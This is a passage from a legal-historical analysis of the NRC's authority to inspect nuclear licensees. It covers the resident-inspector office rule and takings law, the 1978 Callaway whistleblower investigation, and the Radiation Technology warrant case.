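United Nuclear argued that an inspector should not have free, unescorted access to a plant that contained proprietary information. Davis rejected the restriction because the law required federal employees to keep such information confidential and the NRC checked every inspection report for proprietary material before releasing it.

These safeguards control what information leaves the agency but don't limit what an inspector sees. They are adequate if the main risk is publication, but they help less if a company fears that an inspector will later work for a competitor, because he will remember a manufacturing process he has watched for three years. The criminal law against disclosure would still apply to what he had learned in office, but a breach would be hard to detect. Still, if the NRC had accepted United Nuclear's argument, a company could have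 limited inspections by labeling more of its plant proprietary.

Baltimore Gas and Electric objected that resident inspectors would duplicate the work of its quality assurance department. Davis's staff could simply have answered that the department reported to the utility's management, and that an outside inspector is useful partly because he does not. Instead, they said they were still convinced that residents would improve the NRC's inspections "without undue interference in licensees' operations".

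Wisconsin Electric also asked to see inspectors' security questionnaires and background investigations, to check them against its own security requirements. The NRC refused to let licensees examine inspectors' personal files. A utility had an understandable interest in knowing who would be in its plant, but access to the files could have given it leverage over its inspectors. Yankee Atomic wanted the part-time secretary to pass the same screening as employees in protected areas. Davis answered that the secretary would undergo an NRC security check and would not need to enter vital areas.

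Florida Power & Light also argued that the access clause permitted searches that were unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, an issue a federal court later considered in the Radiation Technology case.

### The takings objection after 1982

The law on takings did not favor Florida Power & Light when it wrote in June 1978. Courts generally decided whether a regulation had taken property by weighing several factors, including the economic loss and the owner's reasonable expectations. The Supreme Court set out that approach in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City*, which it decided three days after the NRC's comment period closed. Under that test, losing the use of one room at a power station is trivial.

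In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), however, the Court adopted a stricter rule for permanent physical occupations. It held that such an occupation, when authorized by the government, is a taking no matter how little space it uses or how much the public benefits. The case concerned a New York law that required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings, usually for a single payment of one dollar. The owner of a Manhattan apartment building had sued over a cable and some small boxes on her roof.

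The NRC's office resembles the permanent physical occupation in *Loretto*. Inspectors have exclusive use of the room, the arrangement can last as long as the plant runs, and 250 square feet is much more space than the cable boxes took up. After *Loretto*, Davis's argument that the office was like any other safety expense would no longer have been enough.

The NRC could still have based an argument on the licensee's ownership of the office. The Court said in *Loretto* that states could continue to require landlords to install mailboxes, smoke detectors and similar equipment. In a footnote, it added that a law requiring the landlord to provide the cable installation might raise a different question, since she would then own it and have more control over it. A reactor licensee owns the office, chooses its location and can presumably move the inspector to another suitable room. But the licensee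 cannot use the room, so the office is hard to compare with a smoke detector.

A better defense is that the office is a condition of a license. In *Loretto*, the Court rejected the argument that the landlord had no claim because she could stop renting out her building. But in later cases about building permits, it allowed governments to require owners to give up some property rights in exchange for a permit. The condition must serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit, and the burden must be roughly proportional to the project's effects.

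In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court applied this idea to a California rule that allowed union organizers to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It held, six to three, that the rule was a taking even though the organizers' visits were temporary, because the state had appropriated a right to enter the growers' land. Without an exception for inspections, the ruling would also have threatened paragraph (b)(3), since a resident inspector's right to enter a plant is much broader than the organizers' was.

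Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the majority opinion that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. He thought the two requirements from the permit cases "should not be difficult to satisfy" when the government grants a permit, license or registration on condition that the holder allows reasonable inspections. His examples of such laws included 42 U.S.C. 2201(o), which codifies section 161(o) of the Atomic Energy Act.

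The passage comes close to settling the question for the right of access, but the office is less certain because the passage covers access for inspections, not the continuous use of a room. A court would probably still uphold the office clause. The NRC can refuse a license to a plant whose safety it cannot verify, and the office helps it verify safety. One room is also a small burden compared with the harm a reactor accident could cause.

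The argument is harder to make for plants whose owners received their licenses or permits before 1979, when the office was not yet a condition. Those owners agreed to obey later valid rules, but that agreement does not establish that the office rule was valid. The NRC could reply that a reactor license is an unusually clear government benefit, since private companies could not own reactors before 1954. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit of that kind, but the raisin business had never been closed to private growers.

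If a licensee had won a takings claim, the inspectors would have stayed and the NRC would have owed fair rent, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes. At an assumed $30 per square foot a year, a 250-square-foot office would cost $7,500 a year. Congress now requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees, so licensees as a group would bear most of that cost.

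These small sums may explain why no court appears to have ruled on the office clause. A utility that wanted to challenge the rule in 1979 had 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. It would have been suing its own regulator over the cost of an office while the whole industry was under suspicion after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Copies for fuel plants, storage sites and repositories

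In the same notice, the NRC adopted a nearly identical clause, Section 70.55(c), for plants that fabricate or process reactor fuel. By May 1979 the agency had already assigned one inspector to three such plants in Pennsylvania (at Apollo, Leechburg and Cheswick) and another to a plant in Erwin, Tennessee. Either the NRC's director for nuclear materials or a regional administrator can now request the office space.

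The NRC later used the clause in other parts of its regulations. Section 72.82, on spent fuel storage, has the same 250-square-foot guide and the same right of immediate unfettered access. It also seems to contain a copying error, since the Commission is to supply "Commission equipment" where the reactor rule has "communication equipment". In Section 76.121, the NRC placed the duty on "the Corporation", the United States Enrichment Corporation, which took over the government's uranium enrichment plants.

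Under Section 60.75 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy would also have to give NRC inspectors free office space at an underground repository for nuclear waste. Section 63.75 sets the same requirement for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Because the Department is a federal agency, no private property is involved and the takings objection does not arise. Both sections also contain the "reasonable notice" limit on records that the reactor rule lacks.

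The reactor clause has changed little since 1979. In the current Code of Federal Regulations, the director of reactor regulation makes the request for office space, because the NRC has abolished its old inspection office. The clause also now covers factories licensed to manufacture reactors. Offshore Power Systems had asked in 1978 whether the rule would apply to a manufacturer of floating plants, and the 1979 text left this unclear. The duties in paragraph (b) date from 1979, except for paragraph (b)(4), on announcing an inspector's arrival, which the NRC added in 1988.

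### The new reactor rules of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has been revising its regulations extensively but has so far kept the office clause for conventional reactors. *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, December 2025) amends Parts 50, 70, 72 and 76, among others, but the text of Section 50.70 in force in February 2026 has no expiry date. The July 2026 proposal to revise Part 50 would not change the section.

Part 53 is a new set of licensing rules that can be used for designs other than the usual water-cooled reactors. The commissioners voted for it on March 26, 2026 and published it four days later, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older licensing routes in Parts 50 and 52 remain available.

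The clause appears in Part 53 as Section 53.1610, "Unfettered access for inspections". A short introductory section before it, *General information*, requires every applicant and licensee to ensure that inspectors have unfettered access. Section 53.1610 keeps the rent-free exclusive office, the services, the visual and acoustic privacy, the comparison with regular employees and the part-time secretary. It drops the 250-square-foot guide, so the size of the office need only be adequate and generally commensurate with that of other offices at the site.

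The NRC also wrote Section 53.1610 to cover future plants that may have no resident inspector. The full office requirement applies to a site "with an assigned resident inspector". A site without one must provide temporary space for periodic or special inspections, again comparable to other offices there. The NRC's decision about whether to assign a resident therefore determines how much space a company must provide. That decision does not affect the right of access, which also covers other inspectors whom the regional administrator has identified.

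On April 24, 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposal that would go further for the smallest reactors. The proposed licensing rules, Part 57, cover microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. The NRC published them on May 1 and invited comments until June 15 (Pillsbury, 2026). It would rely on targeted inspections at these plants instead of full-time residents, so a permanent private office would make little sense. Section 57.355 of the proposal concerns unfettered access (NRC, 2026).

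The comparison with employees could also be difficult to apply. Pillsbury points out that the proposal would support autonomous operation. If a microreactor runs with nobody on site, there may be no regular plant employees whose access could set the standard for an inspector's. The NRC would then have to list the places, systems and records an inspector may see and how quickly the owner must provide access.

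## Callaway, 1978: a contractor refuses to open its records

On March 30, 1978, NRC investigators asked the Daniel Construction Company for its records on an ironworker it had fired nine days earlier. Daniel was the general contractor for the two reactors that Union Electric was building at Callaway. The ironworker, William Smart, had been reporting defects in the work to the NRC. Daniel refused, and four days later the NRC threatened to suspend Union Electric's construction permits.

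The dispute lasted almost eleven months and went through two NRC tribunals. The investigators never tried to take the records by force, and construction continued during the appeal.

### Smart's reports and his dismissal

Smart had worked at Callaway for more than a year. *Brief of William Smart in Support of Exception to Initial Decision* (1978), which his lawyers filed with the Appeal Board, gives his account. In the fall of 1977 he noticed defective embedments, the steel plates set into concrete walls to support other parts of the building. He also thought that the reinforcing bars in the walls were wrongly spaced and that Daniel had misidentified who made particular welds. He told his supervisors and later the NRC.

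NRC inspectors promised to keep Smart's name secret and protect him from retaliation. James Keppler, who ran the NRC's Midwest regional office, repeated the promise of protection at Smart's home on December 13, 1977. The officials also asked Smart to go to the site with them that night and show them the defects, which would have made it hard to keep his name secret.

Daniel demoted Smart from general foreman to foreman that month, and he later chose to return to ordinary ironwork. On March 21, 1978, Daniel fired him for allegedly ignoring a foreman's order. Six days later the NRC sent Union Electric a notice of violations and an inspection report that confirmed many of Smart's points, including that at least one rejected embedment had been installed. Union Electric's lawyer later said that these deviations were minor and that the NRC had seen no reason to suspend the permits over them.

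The investigators who came on March 30 wanted to read Daniel's files on Smart and interview employees who knew why he had lost his job. According to the NRC's *Order Action*, a short summary of the case, the agency wanted to know whether Daniel had fired Smart because of his allegations, whether to amend its rules to encourage workers to come forward, and whether the plant might have unsafe conditions. The last question depended partly on the first, because workers who thought Smart had lost his job for talking to the NRC might keep quiet about defects they had seen.

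The April 3 order required Union Electric to show cause why the NRC should not suspend its permits until it submitted to this investigation and all other authorized ones. Union Electric asked for a hearing, and on May 11 the commissioners referred the case to a Licensing Board, which heard such cases first. The NRC's staff argued against Union Electric, and Smart joined as a third party. The parties agreed on the facts in writing, so the board heard no witnesses.

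The Licensing Board ruled for the staff in September. The staff's lawyer and the Appeal Board's chairman both dated the decision September 28, but the NRC's summary gives September 29. Union Electric and Smart both appealed. The Appeal Board heard arguments on January 10, 1979, and upheld the decision on February 23 in ALAB-527.

### Why a firing was a safety matter

Union Electric mainly argued that the NRC had no authority to investigate why a contractor had fired an employee. James Murray, the staff's lawyer, answered this argument in *Staff Brief Opposing Exceptions to Initial Decision* (1978), which quotes the company's brief at length. Union Electric said the courts had never given the NRC "watchdog control over every conceivable industry matter", and it cited decisions that limited the agency's role in antitrust and environmental questions. It also pointed out that nobody had kept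 inspectors away from the construction work, and argued that the NRC could ask other workers if it feared the firing had intimidated them.

Murray replied that the antitrust and environmental powers had their own statutory bases and so did not limit the agency's power over safety. Section 161(o) contains no exception for labor disputes. He said the NRC needed to know why Daniel had fired Smart so that it could decide whether to make a special inspection of the plant and whether to sanction Union Electric.

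The NRC depended on workers because its inspectors saw so little. According to budget figures that Murray cited, inspectors would spend 45,000 hours a year on site at the 92 reactors then under construction, or about 490 hours per reactor. That is less than a quarter of one person's working year. After Daniel's refusal, two inspectors made an unannounced visit to Callaway on April 24 and 25. According to an NRC report, they spent a total of 14 hours on site and found one violation, a failure to repair an embedment by the documented procedure.

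An ironworker sees the reinforcing bars in a wall before the concrete covers them, but an inspector on a short visit usually does not. Smart's lawyers cited a September 1978 report in which the General Accounting Office criticized the NRC for relying on builders to monitor themselves and urged it to seek information from workers. If companies could fire informants without an inquiry, the NRC would lose one of its main ways of learning about hidden defects.

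The staff's argument was weaker on intimidation. Whether other workers kept quiet depended on what they believed about the firing, even if they were wrong about Daniel's motive, so interviewing them would have been more direct than reading Smart's file. Murray doubted that interviews would reveal much and said that the NRC mainly wanted to know whether the company's conduct could have discouraged a reasonable person from speaking up. His argument about Union Electric's fitness to hold its permits was stronger. A utility whose contractor punished people for talking to the NRC might not deserve a permit, and the agency could not learn Daniel's motive by inspecting the construction.

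At the hearing, the Appeal Board's three members pressed Union Electric's lawyer, William Bradford Reynolds, on whether the NRC could investigate the firing of a worker who had reported defects (NRC, *Oral Argument*, 1979). Reynolds accepted that an official could reasonably suspect a cover-up in such a case, but he thought it a "quantum leap" to conclude that the NRC could investigate the firing. He said the agency could act if it had signs of a pattern of retaliation, and that it should then issue a show-cause order under a 1974 law that requires companies to report defects.

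Board member Richard Salzman asked how the NRC could establish a pattern without investigating the firing, and later remarked that every pattern "starts with the first dot". Reynolds had no good answer, because he had conceded that the NRC could look into a policy of retaliation, and an agency can hardly discover such a policy without examining individual cases. The Appeal Board held that the investigation was appropriate, given the NRC's paramount responsibility for public health and safety.

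The ruling does not open every personnel matter to the NRC. Murray accepted that an inspection must relate to the Commission's functions, and this one did because Smart had given the agency safety information, a connection that a dispute over overtime pay would lack.

### Daniel's refusal and Union Electric's permits

Section 50.70 did not mention contractors, and the records on Smart belonged to Daniel, which held no permit. On a strict reading, the rule might not have given the NRC the right to see them. The April order avoided the problem by defining the licensee to include "its employees, agents and contractors" working under the license. Murray likewise described the refusal as the licensee's.

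Union Electric does not seem to have disputed this. By Murray's account, its appeal raised only the NRC's authority to investigate, the need for a warrant and the choice of sanction. At the hearing Reynolds presented the objection to the investigation as the position of both companies. The Appeal Board's holding that the NRC may suspend a permit until the licensee's contractor allows an investigation therefore went largely unopposed, and it is less well tested than the rest of the decision. (The board also held that the NRC needed no warrant, the issue in the later Radiation Technology case.)

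The holding is still sensible, because a utility chooses its contractor and can make access to records a term of the contract. If it could avoid inspection by hiring someone else to do the work, the duty in Section 50.70 would mean little on a construction site.

The holding would be harder to apply to a utility that told its contractor to cooperate but was refused. That utility would have to replace the contractor or risk its permit, although it had done nothing wrong. The NRC could instead subpoena the contractor. It has used subpoenas in later investigations, and the commissioners refused to quash or modify one in *Five Star Products, Inc. and Construction Products Research, Inc.* (1993).

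### The arbitration

Smart's union filed a grievance the day after he was fired, and the dispute went to an arbitrator. Union Electric wanted the NRC to wait for the result, as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can choose to do in such cases. Murray said that waiting was appropriate for an agency that deals with relations between employers and workers, whereas the NRC was concerned with public safety. The Appeal Board agreed that the NRC did not have to wait.

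By then the arbitrator had ruled. Smart's lawyers attached the opinion to *William Smart's Notice of His Reinstatement* (1978). Daniel claimed that a foreman had told Smart to straighten a bent rod in the pit of the plant's pump house, and that Smart had smirked and gone on tying rods. The foreman testified that the place was "dead quiet" at the time. The arbitrator did not believe this, because gangs of ironworkers, carpenters and laborers were at work there. He was not sure that the foreman had given the order, and he found no proof that Smart had heard it.

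The general foreman who decided to fire Smart testified that he had seen an assistant superintendent's truck repeatedly circling the area where Smart worked, and that he had instructions to keep Smart out of several parts of the site. Nobody told him to fire Smart, and the personnel director told him to treat Smart like anyone else. But he concluded that Smart was in a "special position" because Smart had made allegations to the NRC. The arbitrator found that the foreman had used the incident as an excuse to do what he thought the company wanted.

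After the hearing, Daniel argued that Smart should not get his job back even if the firing had been unjustified, because his "numerous allegations" to the NRC showed disloyalty. The arbitrator rejected this argument, partly because Daniel had not raised it at the hearing, and said it cast more doubt on the company's original motive. On November 1, 1978, he ordered Daniel to reinstate Smart with back pay, and Smart returned to work two weeks later.

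The arbitration uncovered much of what the NRC had wanted to know. The arbitrator found that Daniel had not shown that Smart heard the order, and that the alleged disobedience was not the real reason for the firing. At the Appeal Board hearing, the chairman, Alan Rosenthal, described the first as the arbitrator's only finding.

Even so, the arbitration was a poor substitute for an investigation. It took place because Smart's union was willing to pursue his case, and the outcome depended heavily on what one general foreman would admit. According to Rosenthal, the arbitrator did not have the records that the NRC wanted. He also had no reason to ask whether other workers were keeping quiet or whether Union Electric was fit to build a reactor. If the NRC had had to wait for the arbitration, it would have lost seven months while construction continued.

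### Suspension until the company complies

Union Electric called suspension "harsh" and "precipitous". It said safety had been the central issue in every earlier suspension, and the NRC could suspend a permit only for proven misconduct. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and usually gives a licensee a chance to correct a violation before losing its license.

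Murray answered that the suspension would not punish Union Electric for past conduct, since it would begin only if the company kept refusing after the tribunals had found the investigation lawful, and would end as soon as the company complied. Because such a refusal would be willful, the Act did not require a second chance.

Murray also considered the alternatives, a fine or a subpoena. He worried that Union Electric might think a fine worth paying, and he had reason to. Section 234 then limited fines to $5,000 for a violation and $25,000 for all violations in any 30 days, a small expense for a company building two reactors. Congress raised the limit in 1980. Murray thought that the NRC should not need a subpoena to get information from a company it licensed, and that a fine or a subpoena might imply that the agency cared whether the plant got built.

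The last of these reasons is mostly rhetoric, and the case against a subpoena is not strong. The NRC could have subpoenaed Daniel, which had the records, without threatening the jobs of everyone else on the site. But if Daniel had ignored the subpoena, the government would have had to go to federal court. The Appeal Board's holding that suspension was an appropriate sanction does not mean it was the only one.

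The NRC told Union Electric that the company could build the plant only if Daniel opened its records, so the NRC did not have to seize anything. Because Union Electric could not afford a long stoppage, the threat of one gave it a strong reason to put pressure on Daniel, which depended on Union Electric for its contract. Murray acknowledged that Union Electric could in theory keep the records closed and stop work.

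The Licensing Board allowed the NRC's inspection director to suspend the permits, but only 30 days after its decision. Within that time, the parties agreed that construction could continue during the appeal, and the Appeal Board accepted the agreement on October 20. The companies therefore kept the records closed until the final ruling without having to stop work. The delay was tolerable in a dispute over the reason for a firing, but it would have been much worse if the investigators had wanted to inspect a wall that was about to be covered by another.

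The Callaway decision concerned a site with no fuel in the reactor, so it did not address a refusal at a running plant. A suspension at a running plant would shut the reactor down, and the utility would lose revenue and have to buy electricity elsewhere for its customers. The utility would be under more pressure to give in, but the NRC might be more reluctant to act if the shutdown threatened the power supply. A refusal would also be more urgent, since an inspector kept out of a control room could miss the early stages of an accident. The NRC's rules let it make an order effective immediately if public safety requires it or the violation is willful. The staff did not issue an immediately effective order at Callaway, so the case does not show how a tribunal would treat an immediate shutdown over a refused inspection.

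The case also did not show what the NRC would do if a licensee lost its appeal and still refused. The ruling came from a tribunal inside the NRC, so a federal court could have read the Act differently.

### Protection for informants

Smart wanted the NRC to do more than investigate, and he asked the Appeal Board to rule that the agency could order a remedy for a worker fired in retaliation. The staff thought it could not. "We cannot take care of poor Mr. Smart," Murray had told the Licensing Board in August 1978, although he said the NRC could make rules or orders under which a company that fired an informant would lose its license.

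Smart's lawyers based much of their argument on the duty to report defects. A company's officers can report only what they know, and they often learn of a defect from a worker. The lawyers imagined a contractor that put up a sign threatening to dock two days' pay from anyone who mentioned a safety problem. They argued that the NRC would surely act against the permit holder, and that firing an informant could discourage workers from reporting problems just as the sign would.

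The Licensing Board said that the question was not ripe, and the Appeal Board dismissed it as moot because Smart had his job back. According to the NRC's *Legal Citations Index*, the Appeal Board also held that the lack of a rule protecting whistleblowing construction workers did not stop the agency from using its authority case by case.

Congress had meanwhile added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, in a law President Carter signed on November 6, 1978. The section prohibited NRC licensees, applicants, contractors and subcontractors from firing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for giving the NRC safety information. A worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, who had to investigate and could order a remedy. The law came too late to cover Smart's dismissal.

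Union Electric argued that the new law left the NRC with no role in such cases. But Senator Gary Hart, who managed the bill in the Senate, had said on the floor that it was not intended to reduce the NRC's power to investigate alleged discrimination or to suspend a license over it. Murray explained that both agencies needed the same facts, the Labor Department to decide what the worker was owed, and the NRC to consider whether the company was fit to hold a license and whether the plant needed more inspection. He expected the NRC to usually wait for the Labor Department's findings, but it could go ahead at once if safety required it.

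Smart's lawyers warned that a worker who relied on the new law might face a long delay, and some did. In two cases described by the NRC, employees at Florida's Turkey Point plant lost their jobs in 1987 and said they had raised safety concerns. The Secretary of Labor found that their employer, the contractor Bechtel Construction, had violated the law, in October 1992 in one case and July 1993 in the other, but sent both cases back for further proceedings. The NRC had adopted its own ban on such discrimination in a 1982 rule, Section 50.7.

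It is unclear whether the NRC ever completed its investigation of Smart's firing, because the agency's summary of the case ends with the Appeal Board's ruling. On November 1, 1979, exactly a year after the arbitrator's award, Smart telephoned the NRC's regional office to say that a contractor at Callaway was discriminating against him by refusing him work. The NRC's *Employment Discrimination Claimed by Mr. W. Smart* (1979) recorded the complaint without verifying it. The notice also credited his earlier allegations with leading to two major investigations of the plant's construction.

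## Radiation Technology: inspection without a warrant

On May 23, 1978, two weeks after the NRC proposed its office-space rule, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner objected. Nuclear licensees could now argue that NRC inspectors needed one too, and Florida Power & Light raised a Fourth Amendment objection to the office rule the following month. But the Court kept an exception for heavily regulated industries, which the NRC relied on at Callaway and then against Radiation Technology, a small New Jersey company that used radioactive cobalt.

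### The warrant rule and its exception

On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said no, and that the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow kept him out of the employees' area. The Labor Department obtained a court order in December, but Barlow again refused entry and sued.

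The statute let inspectors enter almost any workplace in the country at reasonable times. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. It objected mainly that the statute gave inspectors in the field "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. With a warrant, a neutral official could check that the inspection followed a plan, and the owner would know how far it could go.

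The warrant the Court described is easy to get. The agency need not suspect a violation if it can show that it picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how employees are spread across industries and how often each area should have an inspection. It can also apply without telling the owner, so the inspector's next visit is a surprise. Justice Stevens, who dissented, objected that the Constitution requires probable cause for every warrant and that the majority had diluted the requirement to make warrants fit routine inspections. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable.

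The exception covers "pervasively regulated" businesses. The Court said that some industries, like liquor and firearms, have such a history of government oversight that their owners cannot reasonably expect privacy. It did not decide which other industries qualified. That would depend on each statute's enforcement needs and privacy protections.

The Labor Department had also argued that an owner who lets employees into a work area gives up his privacy there. The Court disagreed because an inspector is not an employee and, without a warrant, has no more right to enter than a member of the public. A year later, the NRC's office rule gave resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, a step the Court had refused to take for ordinary businesses. Because the comparison with employees only defines how much access an inspector gets, the NRC needs either the exception to the warrant requirement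 or the licensee's consent to justify that access.

### The inspections at Rockaway

Radiation Technology exposed medical, cosmetic and other materials to cobalt-60 at a plant in Rockaway, New Jersey. Its license, issued in 1971, was for "byproduct material", the Atomic Energy Act's term for radioactive material produced in a reactor. The company was therefore subject to inspection under Section 30.52 of the Commission's regulations instead of Section 50.70. Section 30.52 requires a licensee to allow inspection "at all reasonable times".

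After an inspection in December 1974, the NRC cited Radiation Technology for letting unauthorized people use radioactive material without supervision, and the company promised to comply. Inspectors visited again in October 1975 and June 1976. On October 27, 1976, they arrived unannounced at about 7:30 in the morning, while the night shift was still at work. The plant superintendent let them in and went with them at first. The inspectors returned on November 1 to finish.

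In January 1977 the NRC charged the company with nine violations and proposed penalties of $4,800. In September 1975 the company had closed an irradiation pool as radioactivity in its water was rising, and had not told the NRC. A water test had found 0.13 microcuries of contamination, above the reporting limit of 0.05. The company's radiation safety officer resigned after he was told not to report the shutdown. Other charges concerned missing warning signs, a drum and a steel container of radioactive waste left unattended, and a repeat of the 1974 offense. Two employees kept their film badges, which measure a worker's exposure, inside wallets in their back pockets, without the company president's knowledge.

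The president, Martin Welt, a physicist who had once worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, represented the company himself through eight days of hearings. In November 1978 the administrative law judge upheld seven charges and imposed a penalty of $3,300. He dismissed the charge about excessive radiation because the NRC had not shown that its instruments were accurate. He also dismissed the charge about the unwatched containers because he thought the company had enough control over its own premises.

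Both sides appealed. On October 16, 1979, the Appeal Board restored the charge about the containers and raised the total to $4,050 (ALAB-567). Its opinion, *In the Matter of Radiation Technology, Inc* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979), criticizes the company for treating safety rules as inconveniences it could ignore.

### The Appeal Board's answer on warrants

Welt had asked the administrative law judge to dismiss the case because the inspectors had no warrant. The judge deferred the question and apparently never ruled on it, and the company left the issue out of its proposed findings. The Appeal Board could have treated the issue as abandoned, but the staff had not asked it to, so the Board decided the question.

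The board held that the industrial use of byproduct material was a pervasively regulated business, like liquor and firearms. Since 1946, anyone who wanted to use such material commercially had needed the government's authorization and had been subject to inspection. The law required the Commission to recall material from a licensee that did not follow its safety standards. The regulations filled more than a hundred printed pages and included notice to licensees to expect inspectors. The board concluded that a company regulated this closely had no expectation of privacy in its use of the material. It cited its own February 1979 ruling that the NRC needed no warrant at Callaway.

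Welt also complained about the hour of the visit and the absence of senior managers. The board replied that an inspection during a company's scheduled working hours was reasonable in itself, because radiation hazards can arise at any hour. If managers had a right to be present, they could control the timing of inspections and prevent surprise visits. But the board said the question would be different if inspectors had demanded records that were not readily available without the managers who kept them.

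In a footnote, the board added that the staff had "ample cause" for the inspection anyway, because it knew of the company's earlier violations and had reports from employees and an outside source that the company was ignoring safety rules. This supports the NRC's decision to inspect but weakens its argument that it needs an exception to the warrant requirement, because with that information it could easily have obtained a warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*, and probably an ordinary one too.

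Welt asked the commissioners to review the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff opposed him in *NRC Staff's Answer in Opposition to Licensee's Petition for Review of ALAB-567* (1979), arguing that only the warrant question might arguably deserve review, but that the Appeal Board had already decided it too clearly to need any. The commissioners let the deadline pass, which counted as a refusal. By then the only authority for warrantless NRC inspections was two decisions by the Appeal Board, a tribunal within the NRC.

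### The district court

Radiation Technology did not pay, and in July 1980 the government sued it in federal district court in New Jersey. Judge Meanor (1981), in *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc*, held that the company was entitled to have the court consider the charges afresh, without deferring to the NRC's findings. He then decided that the facts were clear enough that no trial was needed.

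In court the NRC first argued that the inspectors had not needed a warrant because the plant manager had let them in. Actual consent of this kind, if valid, would have been enough for an inspection of any business. The company replied that the man was not part of its management, and that his consent was invalid because inspectors who arrived at 7:20 a.m. "flashing their badges" had in effect threatened force. Meanor said he could not settle that dispute without hearing evidence, but he did not need to, because he accepted the NRC's alternative argument that it could inspect this kind of business without a warrant.

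The Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Radiation Technology, Inc* (1982), reports that the court found for the NRC on seven violations and approved the penalties as within the agency's discretion. The ruling came nearly five years after the inspection. The NRC had kept visiting in the meantime, including on March 23, 1979, according to its *Inspection No. 030-07022/79-01*.

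The company did not turn the inspectors away at Rockaway. It raised the Fourth Amendment afterward, to keep the evidence out of the penalty case. The ruling therefore allows the NRC to use what it finds without a warrant, but does not settle what its inspectors may do if a licensee refuses them entry. The Supreme Court considered a refusal in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), one of the cases behind the exception. Federal agents had broken into a caterer's liquor storeroom after he refused to open it. The Court said that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of the liquor trade, but had chosen to fine people who refused and had not authorized agents to break in. Section 161(o) does not mention force either, so the NRC would probably need a court order to break in.

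### Consent as the price of a license

The NRC can defend warrantless inspections on two grounds that people often confuse. The first is that the licensee agreed to inspection when it took the license. The second is that the industry is so closely regulated that nobody in it can expect privacy, whether or not they agreed to inspection.

*Barlow's* gives the argument from consent some support. The Court quoted an earlier opinion that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents to the restrictions placed upon him". Nuclear licensees consent more explicitly than most regulated businesses, because their licenses bind them to the inspection rules. Welt, a former employee of the Commission, is very unlikely to have been surprised by those rules.

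However, the licensee consents only "in effect." When the police rely on a person's consent to a search, they have to show that it was voluntary, and the person can usually withdraw it. A licensee that withdraws its consent violates its license. It also cannot do without the license, because possessing cobalt-60 without the government's permission is a crime. A company that had built an irradiation plant could not realistically refuse the inspection clause when its license came up for renewal.

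The NRC could reply that a company made its choice earlier, when it voluntarily entered the cobalt business knowing the terms. This is a fair reply, and a court would probably accept it if the rule was already in force when the company entered. It is weaker for duties the NRC adds later, such as the 1979 office rule.

A more serious problem is that the argument would justify too much. If taking a license amounted to consent, Congress could have avoided *Barlow's* by requiring every plumber to hold a federal license with an inspection clause. The Supreme Court rejected a similar condition in *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926), holding that a state could not require businesses to give up constitutional rights in order to use its highways. Courts therefore have to ask whether the government had a good enough reason to impose the condition. The answer depends mostly on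 the danger of the activity and the need for inspection, and the licensee's signature adds little.

Consent also binds only the people or companies that give it. Daniel Construction had no permit at Callaway, and a worker on the site had not agreed to let anyone read his personnel file.

Neither ruling on Radiation Technology depends on consent by license alone. The Appeal Board quoted the passage from *Barlow's* but based its conclusion on the extent of the regulation, and Meanor treated the license as one part of a larger system of control. Still, the consent argument has the advantage of not needing a history of regulation, because a company in a new industry can agree to inspection on its first day.

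### Pervasive regulation and the problem of age

The exception in *Barlow's* was for industries with a "long tradition of close government supervision". Governments had supervised the liquor trade for centuries, but the nuclear industry, even if dated from the 1946 Act, was only 30 years old when the inspectors came to Rockaway. The Appeal Board did not discuss whether that was long enough.

The Supreme Court largely removed this problem seven weeks before Meanor's ruling. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a Wisconsin quarry company that had turned away a federal mine inspector argued that the government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court said that owners of commercial property are protected from unreasonable intrusions, but not from all inspections. The "pervasiveness and regularity" of the regulation mattered more than its age. Otherwise, the Court said, new industries that posed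 enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never be subject to warrantless searches.

Meanor relied heavily on this remark as encouragement, along with his own reading of the Act and the regulations. The remark helps the NRC, but it was only an illustration in a case about a quarry. The Court did not examine the Atomic Energy Act, and it was imagining "the most carefully structured inspection program". The remark also referred to nuclear power, whereas Radiation Technology was an irradiation plant with no reactor.

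The mine law also limited inspectors more than the nuclear one did. It required at least two inspections of every surface mine each year, so inspectors had little say in which mines to visit. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order. The Atomic Energy Act sets no minimum number of inspections and lets the NRC choose whom to inspect. Similar discretion in the OSHA law had troubled the Court in *Barlow's*. Meanor acknowledged that NRC inspectors might have "somewhat more discretion" than mine inspectors, but he thought the detailed regulations made up for it because they gave the company notice of what inspectors would check and limited inspections to reasonable times.

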